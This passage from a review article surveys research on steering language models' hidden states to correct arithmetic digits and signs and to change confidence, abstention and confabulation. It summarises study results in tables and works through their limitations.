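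The effect of steering can depend heavily on the direction and strength chosen. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes for general concepts, rather than errors, to directions with a large effect on later computation. Steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model family, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of medical triage, steering at a strength of 1 corrected five missed hazards and caused five new misses. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and caused four, a benefit that testing only the lower strength would have missed. Even at the higher strength, 76% of the misses remained uncorrected.

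For addition, Dalton tried to change a carry inside Olmo-3-7B's written solutions. The test used pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. A method that learned which part of the hidden state to swap between the two problems produced the full expected answer for 1 of 64 pairs in the earlier version of the model and 8 of 64 in the final version. Patching the hidden states of the eight tokens before the column's calculation, at layer 27, never produced the full expected answer.

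Dalton notes that these failures could mean that the model spreads the carry across many components, that the experiments targeted the wrong place, or that the model doesn't use a separate carry at all. Swaps of digit-specific neurons in *Modular Arithmetic* worked much more often, but those sums had no carries. Small models' hidden states can therefore control individual digits of a sum, at least when the replacement comes from a suitable second problem.

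### Steering that makes the model show its work

Steering towards correct answers has also succeeded. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering had a significant effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, whereas random directions had none. *COMPASS* (2026) provides a larger example, from mathematics. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy asked models to answer problems directly, then computed the average difference between right and wrong cases in every attention head at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

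They then chose eight heads to steer. For each head, they estimated how much pushing it towards the correct cases would raise the scores of first words that usually preceded right answers. For comparison, they tested an older method that steers the heads whose probes best predict correctness.

| Heads steered | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
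| None | 66.8% | 42.4% | 76.2% | 55.2% |
| Most accurate probes | 73.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 30.6% |
| Largest predicted effect on the first word | 83.7% | 45.2% | 89.8% | 77.8% |

Choosing heads by probe accuracy made three of the four results worse, which is further evidence that good detectors aren't necessarily good places to intervene. The direction of the intervention also mattered in a separate test of Llama on GSM8K, where the correct direction raised accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9% and the opposite one lowered it to 46.8%.

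Steering improved accuracy by making the models write short derivations instead of answering directly. Right answers tended to start with "To", as in "To find the total", while wrong ones tended to start with a dollar sign. The average GSM8K reply grew from 93 to 143 tokens for Llama and from 68 to 138 for Qwen. This reliance on longer replies limits what the improvement means for confabulated products, because a model that may write only digits couldn't benefit in the same way, and Yuan and colleagues' models were already writing out their steps.

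### Reversing a wrong sign

The clearest case of steering that changes a specific wrong token comes from larger models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, by Shradha Agarwal, Tariq J. and Deepak Rajbhar, examines solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. The five models in the steering tests had 14 to 72 billion parameters. They computed determinants, which are sums and differences of products from a grid of numbers, and solved calculus problems using integration by parts, which introduces a minus sign each time. In one solution, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 323 instead of 83.

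Agarwal and colleagues replayed each solution by teacher forcing. At every layer, they converted the hidden state just before the sign into token scores and measured how much higher the written sign scored than the other sign. In 70% to 100% of the wrong solutions with a clear preference, depending on the model and task, this margin was largest in the last quarter of the layers.

Correct solutions also peaked late, except for Gemma's determinants, where only 36% did. A late peak therefore does not indicate an error. It may partly reflect the method, since late-layer states are closest to the format from which the model normally produces its scores.

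To change the sign, the researchers subtracted the output vector for plus from the one for minus, adjusted the result for the final normalization and scaled it to length 1. They removed this direction from two late layers, using Yuan and colleagues' formula with a strength of 3. This turned 13 of 14 minus signs into plus signs in a held-out set of wrong calculus solutions by Llama 3.3 70B. A random direction of equal size changed 1 of 923 signs across all models.

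These are the full results for minus signs, combining the held-out solutions with those used to choose the layers:

| Model | Wrong solutions, determinants | Wrong solutions, calculus | Correct solutions, determinants | Correct solutions, calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
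| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

Steering along this direction removes minus signs whether or not they are correct. It changed none of Llama's 118 correct plus signs across both tasks. If Llama wrote 100 minus signs in determinants and 10 were wrong, steering all of them at the observed rates would change 3 or 4 of the wrong signs and about 85 of the 90 correct ones. Steering would help only if another method identified the wrong minus signs first.

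The results also cover only the sign token. At high strengths, full solutions often ended without a readable answer, so Agarwal and colleagues could not measure at scale how many final results became correct. Of the 42 determinant signs that changed in Llama, nine had been right before the change, even though the solutions were wrong.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

Phi-4 had the latest peaks of the five models but hardly responded to steering. It preferred the wrong sign unusually strongly, by a median of 17.8 logits on determinants. The medians for Gemma, Llama and Qwen were mostly between 5.5 and 7.5, and Mistral's were lower. Steering cut Phi-4's lead to about 58% of its original size, so a typical lead would still have been about 10 logits.

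The preference also came from many layers at once. On determinants, about 15 layers pushed towards the written sign, but replacing the output of all 15 with averages reduced the lead by only 1.3 logits, apparently because other layers compensated.

Much stronger steering, at a strength of 12 on a single layer, changed 12 of 57 wrong determinant signs. The direction could therefore influence Phi-4's output even though the standard test found almost no effect, so a failed edit doesn't rule out a causal signal.

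### Why a digit is harder to correct than a sign

If a model wrongly writes minus, lowering the score of minus is enough to correct it, because plus is the only realistic alternative. Lowering the score of a wrong digit produces whichever of the nine other digits had the second-highest score, and that digit may also be wrong. In the earlier example of 368 for 27 × 14, this would give the correct answer, 378, if 7 had the second-highest score for the middle digit. If 5 did, the model would write 358.

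An error detector is also more useful for signs than for digits. A perfect detector would reveal the correct sign, so a researcher would know which way to steer, but for a wrong digit it would still leave nine possibilities. Long additions are easier to correct than products because most wrong digits in Wen and colleagues' tests were off by one. This usually leaves two candidates, and a probe for the direction of the carry error might distinguish them.

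In the sign experiments, the arithmetic after the error was usually correct, so one change could in principle repair the whole solution. But when a model gives a product directly, several digits can be wrong, each needing its own correction, and correcting the first digit doesn't guarantee that the later ones will be right.

### Breaking right answers and repairing wrong ones

A model might also be easier to push into an error than out of one. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 61 prompts, only four of them mathematical. The others asked about facts, contained false claims or mentioned invented people and places. Akarlar sampled each prompt 20 times, and 27 prompts produced at least two right and two wrong answers, including "47 × 23 =" and "7! =".

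The patching experiment used eight of these 27 prompts, with three trials each. Akarlar took a hidden state from a wrong answer and inserted it at one layer of a right answer to the same prompt, just after the first generated token, then did the reverse. At the most effective layers, the model switched to a wrong answer in 87.5% of trials and to a right one in 33.3%. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%.

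Akarlar interprets the results to mean that wrong answers act like a deep valley, which is easy for a model to enter and hard to leave. The comparison doesn't establish this. A fresh sample from these prompts was right only 10.4% of the time, so the model already tended towards other answers, and any disturbance of a right answer might have had a similar effect. The control experiments with unrelated or wrong states don't rule this out, because they all started from wrong answers.

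The measurements are also noisy, with 24 trials for each layer. Akarlar reports the repair rate for patching layer 20 at the same step as 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different parts of the paper. The main evidence that repair requires patching over several steps is a rise from 12.5% to 33.3% when the patch covered four steps instead of one, but that rise is no larger than the spread among the repeated measurements.

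Agarwal and colleagues also tried both to repair wrong determinant signs and to break correct ones, using average hidden states from other solutions. States from correct solutions repaired few wrong signs. At one layer in Llama, they appeared to repair 27 of 189, but only 8 when they came from solutions with the same written sign. States from wrong solutions didn't break any of Llama's 130 correct signs. They conclude that errors are easier to insert than to repair, but in their strongest example, they changed 79 of Mistral's 107 correct signs by subtracting the sign direction instead of patching. Neither study shows that wrong arithmetic answers are harder to change than right ones.

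### Passing the numbers to a calculator

Another approach is to read the problem from the hidden states and have a program solve it. *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, a draft article by Videla, describes a system that does this for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes identify the operation and the two numbers, mainly from hidden states at layer 22, and Python calculates the result. The system is not allowed to use the prompt's text, so it tests whether the hidden states contain a complete description of the problem.

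Videla tested four operations on pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. The model's own accuracy in this table follows from the reported gains:

| Operation | Model alone | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.3% | 86.5% |
| Division with remainder | 21.6% | 90.9% |
| Greatest common divisor | 32.8% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 0.3% | 96.9% |

The calculator also stayed off for all 10,200 prompts that contained numbers or quoted arithmetic but didn't ask for a calculation. Videla wrote those prompts within the same project, so they may not cover everything a user would type.

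The system shows that Llama usually retained the operation and both numbers even when it would have given a wrong product. It doesn't show that the model held the product, because Python did the multiplication. When Videla replaced the states for one problem's numbers with those from another, the calculator's answers changed to match. This confirms where the system gets its inputs, but the model's own calculation could still use different information.

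An ordinary program can extract the same numbers from the text more reliably and without access to the model's hidden states. The method also failed to transfer to a Qwen model, where the probes never recovered both numbers correctly. One reason may be that the two models split numbers into tokens differently.

Videla originally aimed to write the calculator's result back into the hidden states and let the model continue. In tests, changing a single place in the model was no more accurate than changing the output token or its score, and it disturbed the surrounding text more. The correct answer also had to come from outside the model, as it did for the output vectors in Hongchao Zhang's experiment. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided that requirement by moving the model's own hidden states between layers, which made models better at checking sums but not at calculating them.

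## Changing hidden states to alter confidence and abstention

Steering has rarely corrected a wrong digit, but a model can decline to answer without computing the right one. Several researchers have therefore tried to change how confident a model is, or how readily it abstains by saying something like "I don't know".

Abstention can raise a model's accuracy on the problems it answers without correcting any answers. Suppose a model answers 100 multiplication problems and gets 40 right. If it had abstained on 30 of the problems it got wrong and 5 of those it got right, 35 of its remaining 65 answers would be right. Its accuracy on the problems it answered would rise from 40% to 54%, but it would give five fewer right answers.

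More generally, if a model would get R of N problems right and withholds r right and w wrong answers, the accuracy of the rest is

(R − r) / (N − r − w).

Accuracy on the answered problems exceeds R/N, the accuracy without abstention, only if the withheld answers are right less often than the full set. Abstaining on 35 problems at random would withhold about 14 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so accuracy would stay at about 40%.

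In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a few signals from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states and withheld answers that the classifier rated as unlikely to be right. They tested this on 7,021 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The last two columns are derived from the reported accuracies.

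| Minimum predicted chance of being right | Questions answered | Accuracy among answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,021 | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 6,293 | 66.0% | 533 | 195 |
| 50% | 4,522 | 75.9% | 1,584 | 915 |
| 60% | 3,709 | 81.3% | 1,980 | 1,332 |
| 70% | 3,003 | 86.6% | 2,270 | 1,748 |

Raising the minimum from 60% to 70% improved accuracy by five points but withheld another 416 right answers to avoid 290 wrong ones. When the model was given "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose it on only 619 questions and got 63.7% of the rest right.

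### Pushing small models towards refusal

Kazei tested whether changing the hidden state could turn confabulated answers into refusals, using 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events from after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. It refused only questions about recent events, and nearly all of its refusals began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

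A probe on the hidden state before the first word distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best predictor that used only the question. The probe's advantage was larger in Gemma 2 2B, at 16.3 percentage points, but in Llama 3.2 3B it was only 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits. Llama refused almost every question about recent events that it couldn't answer, so the question alone predicted its refusals well. On two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe beat the question-only predictors of Llama's refusals by 18 and 25 points.

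Kazei then added the probe's direction to Qwen's hidden state once, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's output step. The test used 30 questions from each group. In this table, push strength is a multiple of the hidden state's average length, and negative values mean a push away from refusal.

| Original reply | Result after the push | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
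| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Actual refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Actual refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Correct answer | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |
| Correct | Wrong answer | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 33% |

Strong steering made nearly every wrong reply begin like a refusal, but fewer than a third of them became actual refusals. When Kazei asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the unsteered model named Luis Llosa. The steered model began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

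Steering towards refusal also changed correct answers, turning more of them into wrong answers than into refusals. If the rates at a strength of 0.9 applied to the 100 problems above, steering would turn 18 of the 60 wrong answers into refusals, but only about 23 of the 40 right answers would stay right and about 12 would become wrong. In Kazei's tests, 0% to 10% of the originally wrong answers became right, so accuracy among the remaining answers would be between 30% and 38%, compared with 40% without steering.

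The opposite push kept 93% to 100% of correct answers correct. At its strongest, it turned 23 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers and only two into correct ones, so removing a refusal rarely uncovered a correct answer.

### How much depends on the opening word

To test whether steering did more than choose the first word, Kazei made Qwen start its reply with "As" without changing its hidden state. This produced 11 refusals from the same 30 wrong answers, compared with 9 under steering. Starting with "No" produced 8 refusals and 2 correct answers. The results of the three methods are too close to tell apart with samples this small, which suggests that steering affected the reply mainly by choosing its opening.

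Kazei found two other directions that had the same effect. One came from directly optimizing the push to produce a refusal opening. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that here described each hidden state as a combination of 50 features from a dictionary of 32,768. Pushing along a single feature linked to the word "as" made all 30 wrong replies open like refusals at about half the strength the probe's direction needed, but the share of actual refusals again levelled off at around 30%.

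The same dictionary contained no comparable feature for confabulation. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topics, phrasing and formatting. Kazei suggests that Qwen attempts an answer by default and confabulates when it lacks the fact, without entering a distinct internal state. But the autoencoder could have missed such a feature, because it captured only about half the variation in the hidden states and was trained on an earlier version of the model.

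Gemma 2 2B seemed easier to steer at first because a push about six times as long as the hidden state itself turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals. Pushes in the same direction at 0.31 and 0.92 times the hidden state's length did this for 30% and 40% of wrong answers, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. The opposite push hardly affected Gemma's refusals at these two strengths. Llama 3.2 3B had only 12 suitable wrong answers, and very strong pushes in either direction produced more refusals, so its results don't show that the direction mattered.

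Useful abstention also requires a way to identify wrong answers. On PopQA, hidden states improved predictions of correctness over the best question-only predictor by 24.9 points for Llama but only 4.4 for Qwen. On TriviaQA, the gains were 21.3 and 9.6 points. Most of Llama's advantage remained after Kazei excluded refusals. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse some questions that it would otherwise answer wrongly, which may explain the difference between the models. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

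Steering Qwen along its hidden-state direction for correct answers did not work. Strong pushes both toward and away from correctness fixed 17% of wrong answers and made a similar share of right ones wrong. If the direction controlled correctness, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

### Turning confidence up and down

A much larger model responded to far weaker steering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. They built a confidence direction from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. The model had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining on half of these questions, and only weakly on the other half. The direction was the difference between the average hidden states of the two halves. They added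 or subtracted this direction at one layer at a time, scaled to at most 6% of the hidden state's length.

On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy among its answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two settings. These figures imply the following totals:

| Steering | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
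|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 99 | 68 | 333 |
| High confidence | 250 | 215 | 35 |

The high-confidence setting produced about 151 more right answers and 147 more wrong ones. If steering changed only whether the model answered, about half the answers that low-confidence steering suppressed would have been right. Steering strongly controlled how often the model abstained, but the model was only slightly more likely to abstain when it would have answered wrongly.

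Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acted on its confidence. This breakdown is hard to interpret because the model abstained by writing the number 5, which it did whenever 5 was its most probable option. Shifting probability away from 5 is therefore almost the same thing as making the model abstain less.

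Their tests without steering are better evidence that confidence influences abstention, because they measured confidence before offering the option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Offering the option to abstain raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to 69.1%, but lowered the share of all questions it answered correctly from 63.7% to 30.0%.

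### Confidence and the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* by having models answer a question and rate their confidence, with no mention of abstention in the prompt. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

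Kumaran measured how well the rating predicted each outcome and took the difference:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

Across 46 combinations of models, question sets, prompts and rating formats, the ratings predicted the decision considerably better than they predicted correctness, with an average gap of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero.

Ratings that contain only evidence about correctness can still produce a positive gap. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below some threshold, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, even if it was only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In four models that didn't write out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better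 than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

In Gemma 4 31B, a probe read the hidden state immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the question about abstaining. It predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model later abstained. Confidence steering in Gemma 3 27B may have been so unselective because the direction mainly represents willingness to commit to an answer, so changing it makes the model withhold or give right and wrong answers alike.

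The models in Kumaran's main tests had at least 27 billion parameters. Small models may offer less variation in confidence to work with, since more than nine in ten of their usable ratings in Cacioli's trivia tests were 95 or higher.

### Strengthening signs of uncertainty

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, steered a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it answered questions about short stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The question is whether it is in the blue box. It could be in the red box instead, so "I don't know" is the right answer. In a matching story, the pencil isn't in the red box either, so the answer is yes.

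Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, tools related to sparse autoencoders that break a layer's computation into features. They identified 20 features that were more active when the story left the answer open and that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Setting these features to zero removed expressions of uncertainty from replies that had been rightly uncertain. Removing the top 20 certainty features did not change replies that were rightly certain. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small set of features overrides it. This resembles Kazei's account of Qwen3-1.7B.

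They then tripled the activity of the uncertainty features in cases where the model had wrongly committed to an answer:

| How the model expressed uncertainty | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Confidence score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The numerical scores barely moved because the model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in the errors.

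These corrections differ from abstention on a multiplication problem because "I don't know" was the correct answer in the stories, whereas a product always has a definite value. The test also applied the change only to known errors, so it doesn't show how often the same change would make the model doubt a justified answer. A separate test suggests that it sometimes would. When the model answered questions about ordinary events, such as whether someone could start a fire using kindling, strengthening the features made some appropriately confident replies more tentative.

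### Less uncertainty with almost the same errors

Reducing a model's uncertainty can leave most of its mistakes in place. Patel and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by whether the model was right and by the entropy of its probabilities for the four answers. They treated the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. Using sparse autoencoders, they then looked for features that were more active in two comparisons:

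- uncertain right answers with confident right answers, which isolates uncertainty
- confident wrong answers with confident right answers, which isolates incorrectness

In Llama 3.1 8B, 700 features responded only to uncertainty, 255 only to incorrectness and 102 to both. The researchers switched off the leading features of each type one at a time. Switching off a single uncertainty feature in the last layer cut accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Of the 137 incorrectness features tested, 68% had almost no effect, and the average change in accuracy was −0.03 points. On this test, most features that marked errors did not appear to cause them. The sorting was also sensitive to the definition of confidence, as only 7.5% of the incorrectness features stayed in that group under a looser definition.

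The features that responded to both were the only ones whose removal improved accuracy. Patel and colleagues used half the questions to select features whose removal reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. They then switched off these features together on the other half.

| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, features off | Entropy, unchanged | Entropy, features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
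| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.91% | 63.01% | 0.824 | 0.205 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.65% | 67.85% | 0.529 | 0.278 |

Switching off equally many random features changed accuracy by at most 0.05 points. Llama gained about 77 correct answers out of 7,021 questions, and Gemma gained only about 14. Llama's entropy fell by 75%, although it still got 37% of the questions wrong. This probably makes confabulated answers harder to spot, because the model became much more certain without becoming much more accurate. When the researchers selected features only for reducing entropy, accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

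The classifier in the abstention example used three of the features that responded to both. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for entropy alone. The classifier therefore ranked answers no better than the model's output probabilities did, but it didn't require running the model's later layers.

### An apparent success that increased confabulation

An intervention can also have a large, statistically clear harmful effect. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML 2026), Vicentino studied features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with a single feature did not improve the model's choices about when to refuse.

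Removing 200 features together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than expected from removing random ones, and it made the model confabulate more. When another language model graded the answers on familiar subjects, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and the share of correct answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. Before this grading, the effect had looked like an improvement in calibration.

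To detect this, researchers have to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, before and after the change. The refusal rate alone would not have revealed it, and neither could a comparison with random features, which tests only whether the chosen features matter more than others.

### Confidence in long written solutions

In models that reason at length, changing confidence mostly affects how long they keep checking their work. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) covers three models with 32 billion parameters. In 84% to 89% of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer but typically proposed it five to nine times before finishing.

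At each proposal, the researchers asked the models for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They used the average difference between the hidden states behind high and low ratings as a confidence direction. Steering towards high confidence after a proposal shortened the rest of the solution by an average of 1,323 tokens, and steering towards low confidence lengthened it by 2,511. Accuracy changed little in either case, so lowering the models' confidence mainly produced more checking.

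Cheng and colleagues also applied a weak push towards high confidence throughout the solution, or only after the first 5,000 tokens. These are the average changes over five sets of mathematics and science questions:

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
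| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

The losses tended to be larger on hard problems. Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with steering from the start, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.6 points. The AIME drop is about six of 120 solutions, so its exact size is uncertain, but it makes sense that checking would help more on hard problems.

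### Inserting doubt as text

Researchers can also change a model's hidden states indirectly by adding text to its context. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* tests this on solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. The models rated their confidence after every step, and another language model located the first wrong step in each failed solution. The experiment replaced the ratings at that step with either 95% or 10% and let the original model continue. It made the same change in solutions that were correct so far. The table shows how often the model reached the right final answer.

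| Model | Wrong step, rated 95% | Wrong step, rated 10% | Correct steps, rated 95% | Correct steps, rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating helped all four models recover from errors but also made them abandon correct work. Explicitly telling the models to recheck earlier steps after a low rating helped them recover more. In Phi-4, 38.5% of the failed solutions then ended correctly. In Llama, the same instruction also increased the damage to correct solutions from 13.0 to 22.8 percentage points.

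Whether the method helps overall depends on how often a detector is right when it flags a step. If a low rating repairs a share g of wrong solutions and ruins a share l of correct ones, the detector's flags must be right more often than

l / (g + l).

For Qwen without the extra instruction, this is 3.5 / (6.3 + 3.5), or 36%. It is 56% for Llama, 67% for Mistral and 45% for Phi-4. These figures may be too low for some models, because they compare a low rating with an inserted rating of 95% instead of the model's own. With its own ratings, Llama recovered from 13.4% of errors, not 10.6%. If the damage to correct solutions stayed the same, its flags would have to be right about 64% of the time.

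A detector for Gemma 2 2B's short additions would probably fall short of all these figures, because even at 95% accuracy only about one in six of its flags would be correct. Flags would be far more reliable on long multiplications, but a model that replies with only a number has no later step where it can fix an error.

### What remains untested on bare arithmetic

None of these experiments steered a small model's confidence or abstention while it answered bare sums or products. Kazei's models were small enough, but they answered factual questions. The work with inserted ratings is closest in subject, but those models had at least 7 billion parameters and wrote out their steps.

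The refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B might not work the same way on arithmetic. The model's refusals all concerned recent events, and a problem such as 347 × 892 contains no date to trigger them. An instruction to reply with only an integer would also conflict with any refusal. The features that Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened responded to stories that left the answer open, whereas a multiplication problem always has one definite answer.

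A direct test would be to give a small model a mixture of sums and products, steer it towards abstaining, and count how many right and wrong answers disappear. The test should compare steering with simply inviting the model to say "I don't know", which Kim and colleagues found greatly reduced confabulation on factual questions. It should also compare steering with a rule that uses only the question, which would be hard to beat. By Yadav's figures, declining every product in an equal mixture of sums and products would raise the accuracy of the answers Qwen2.5-1.5B gives from about 50% to 92%.
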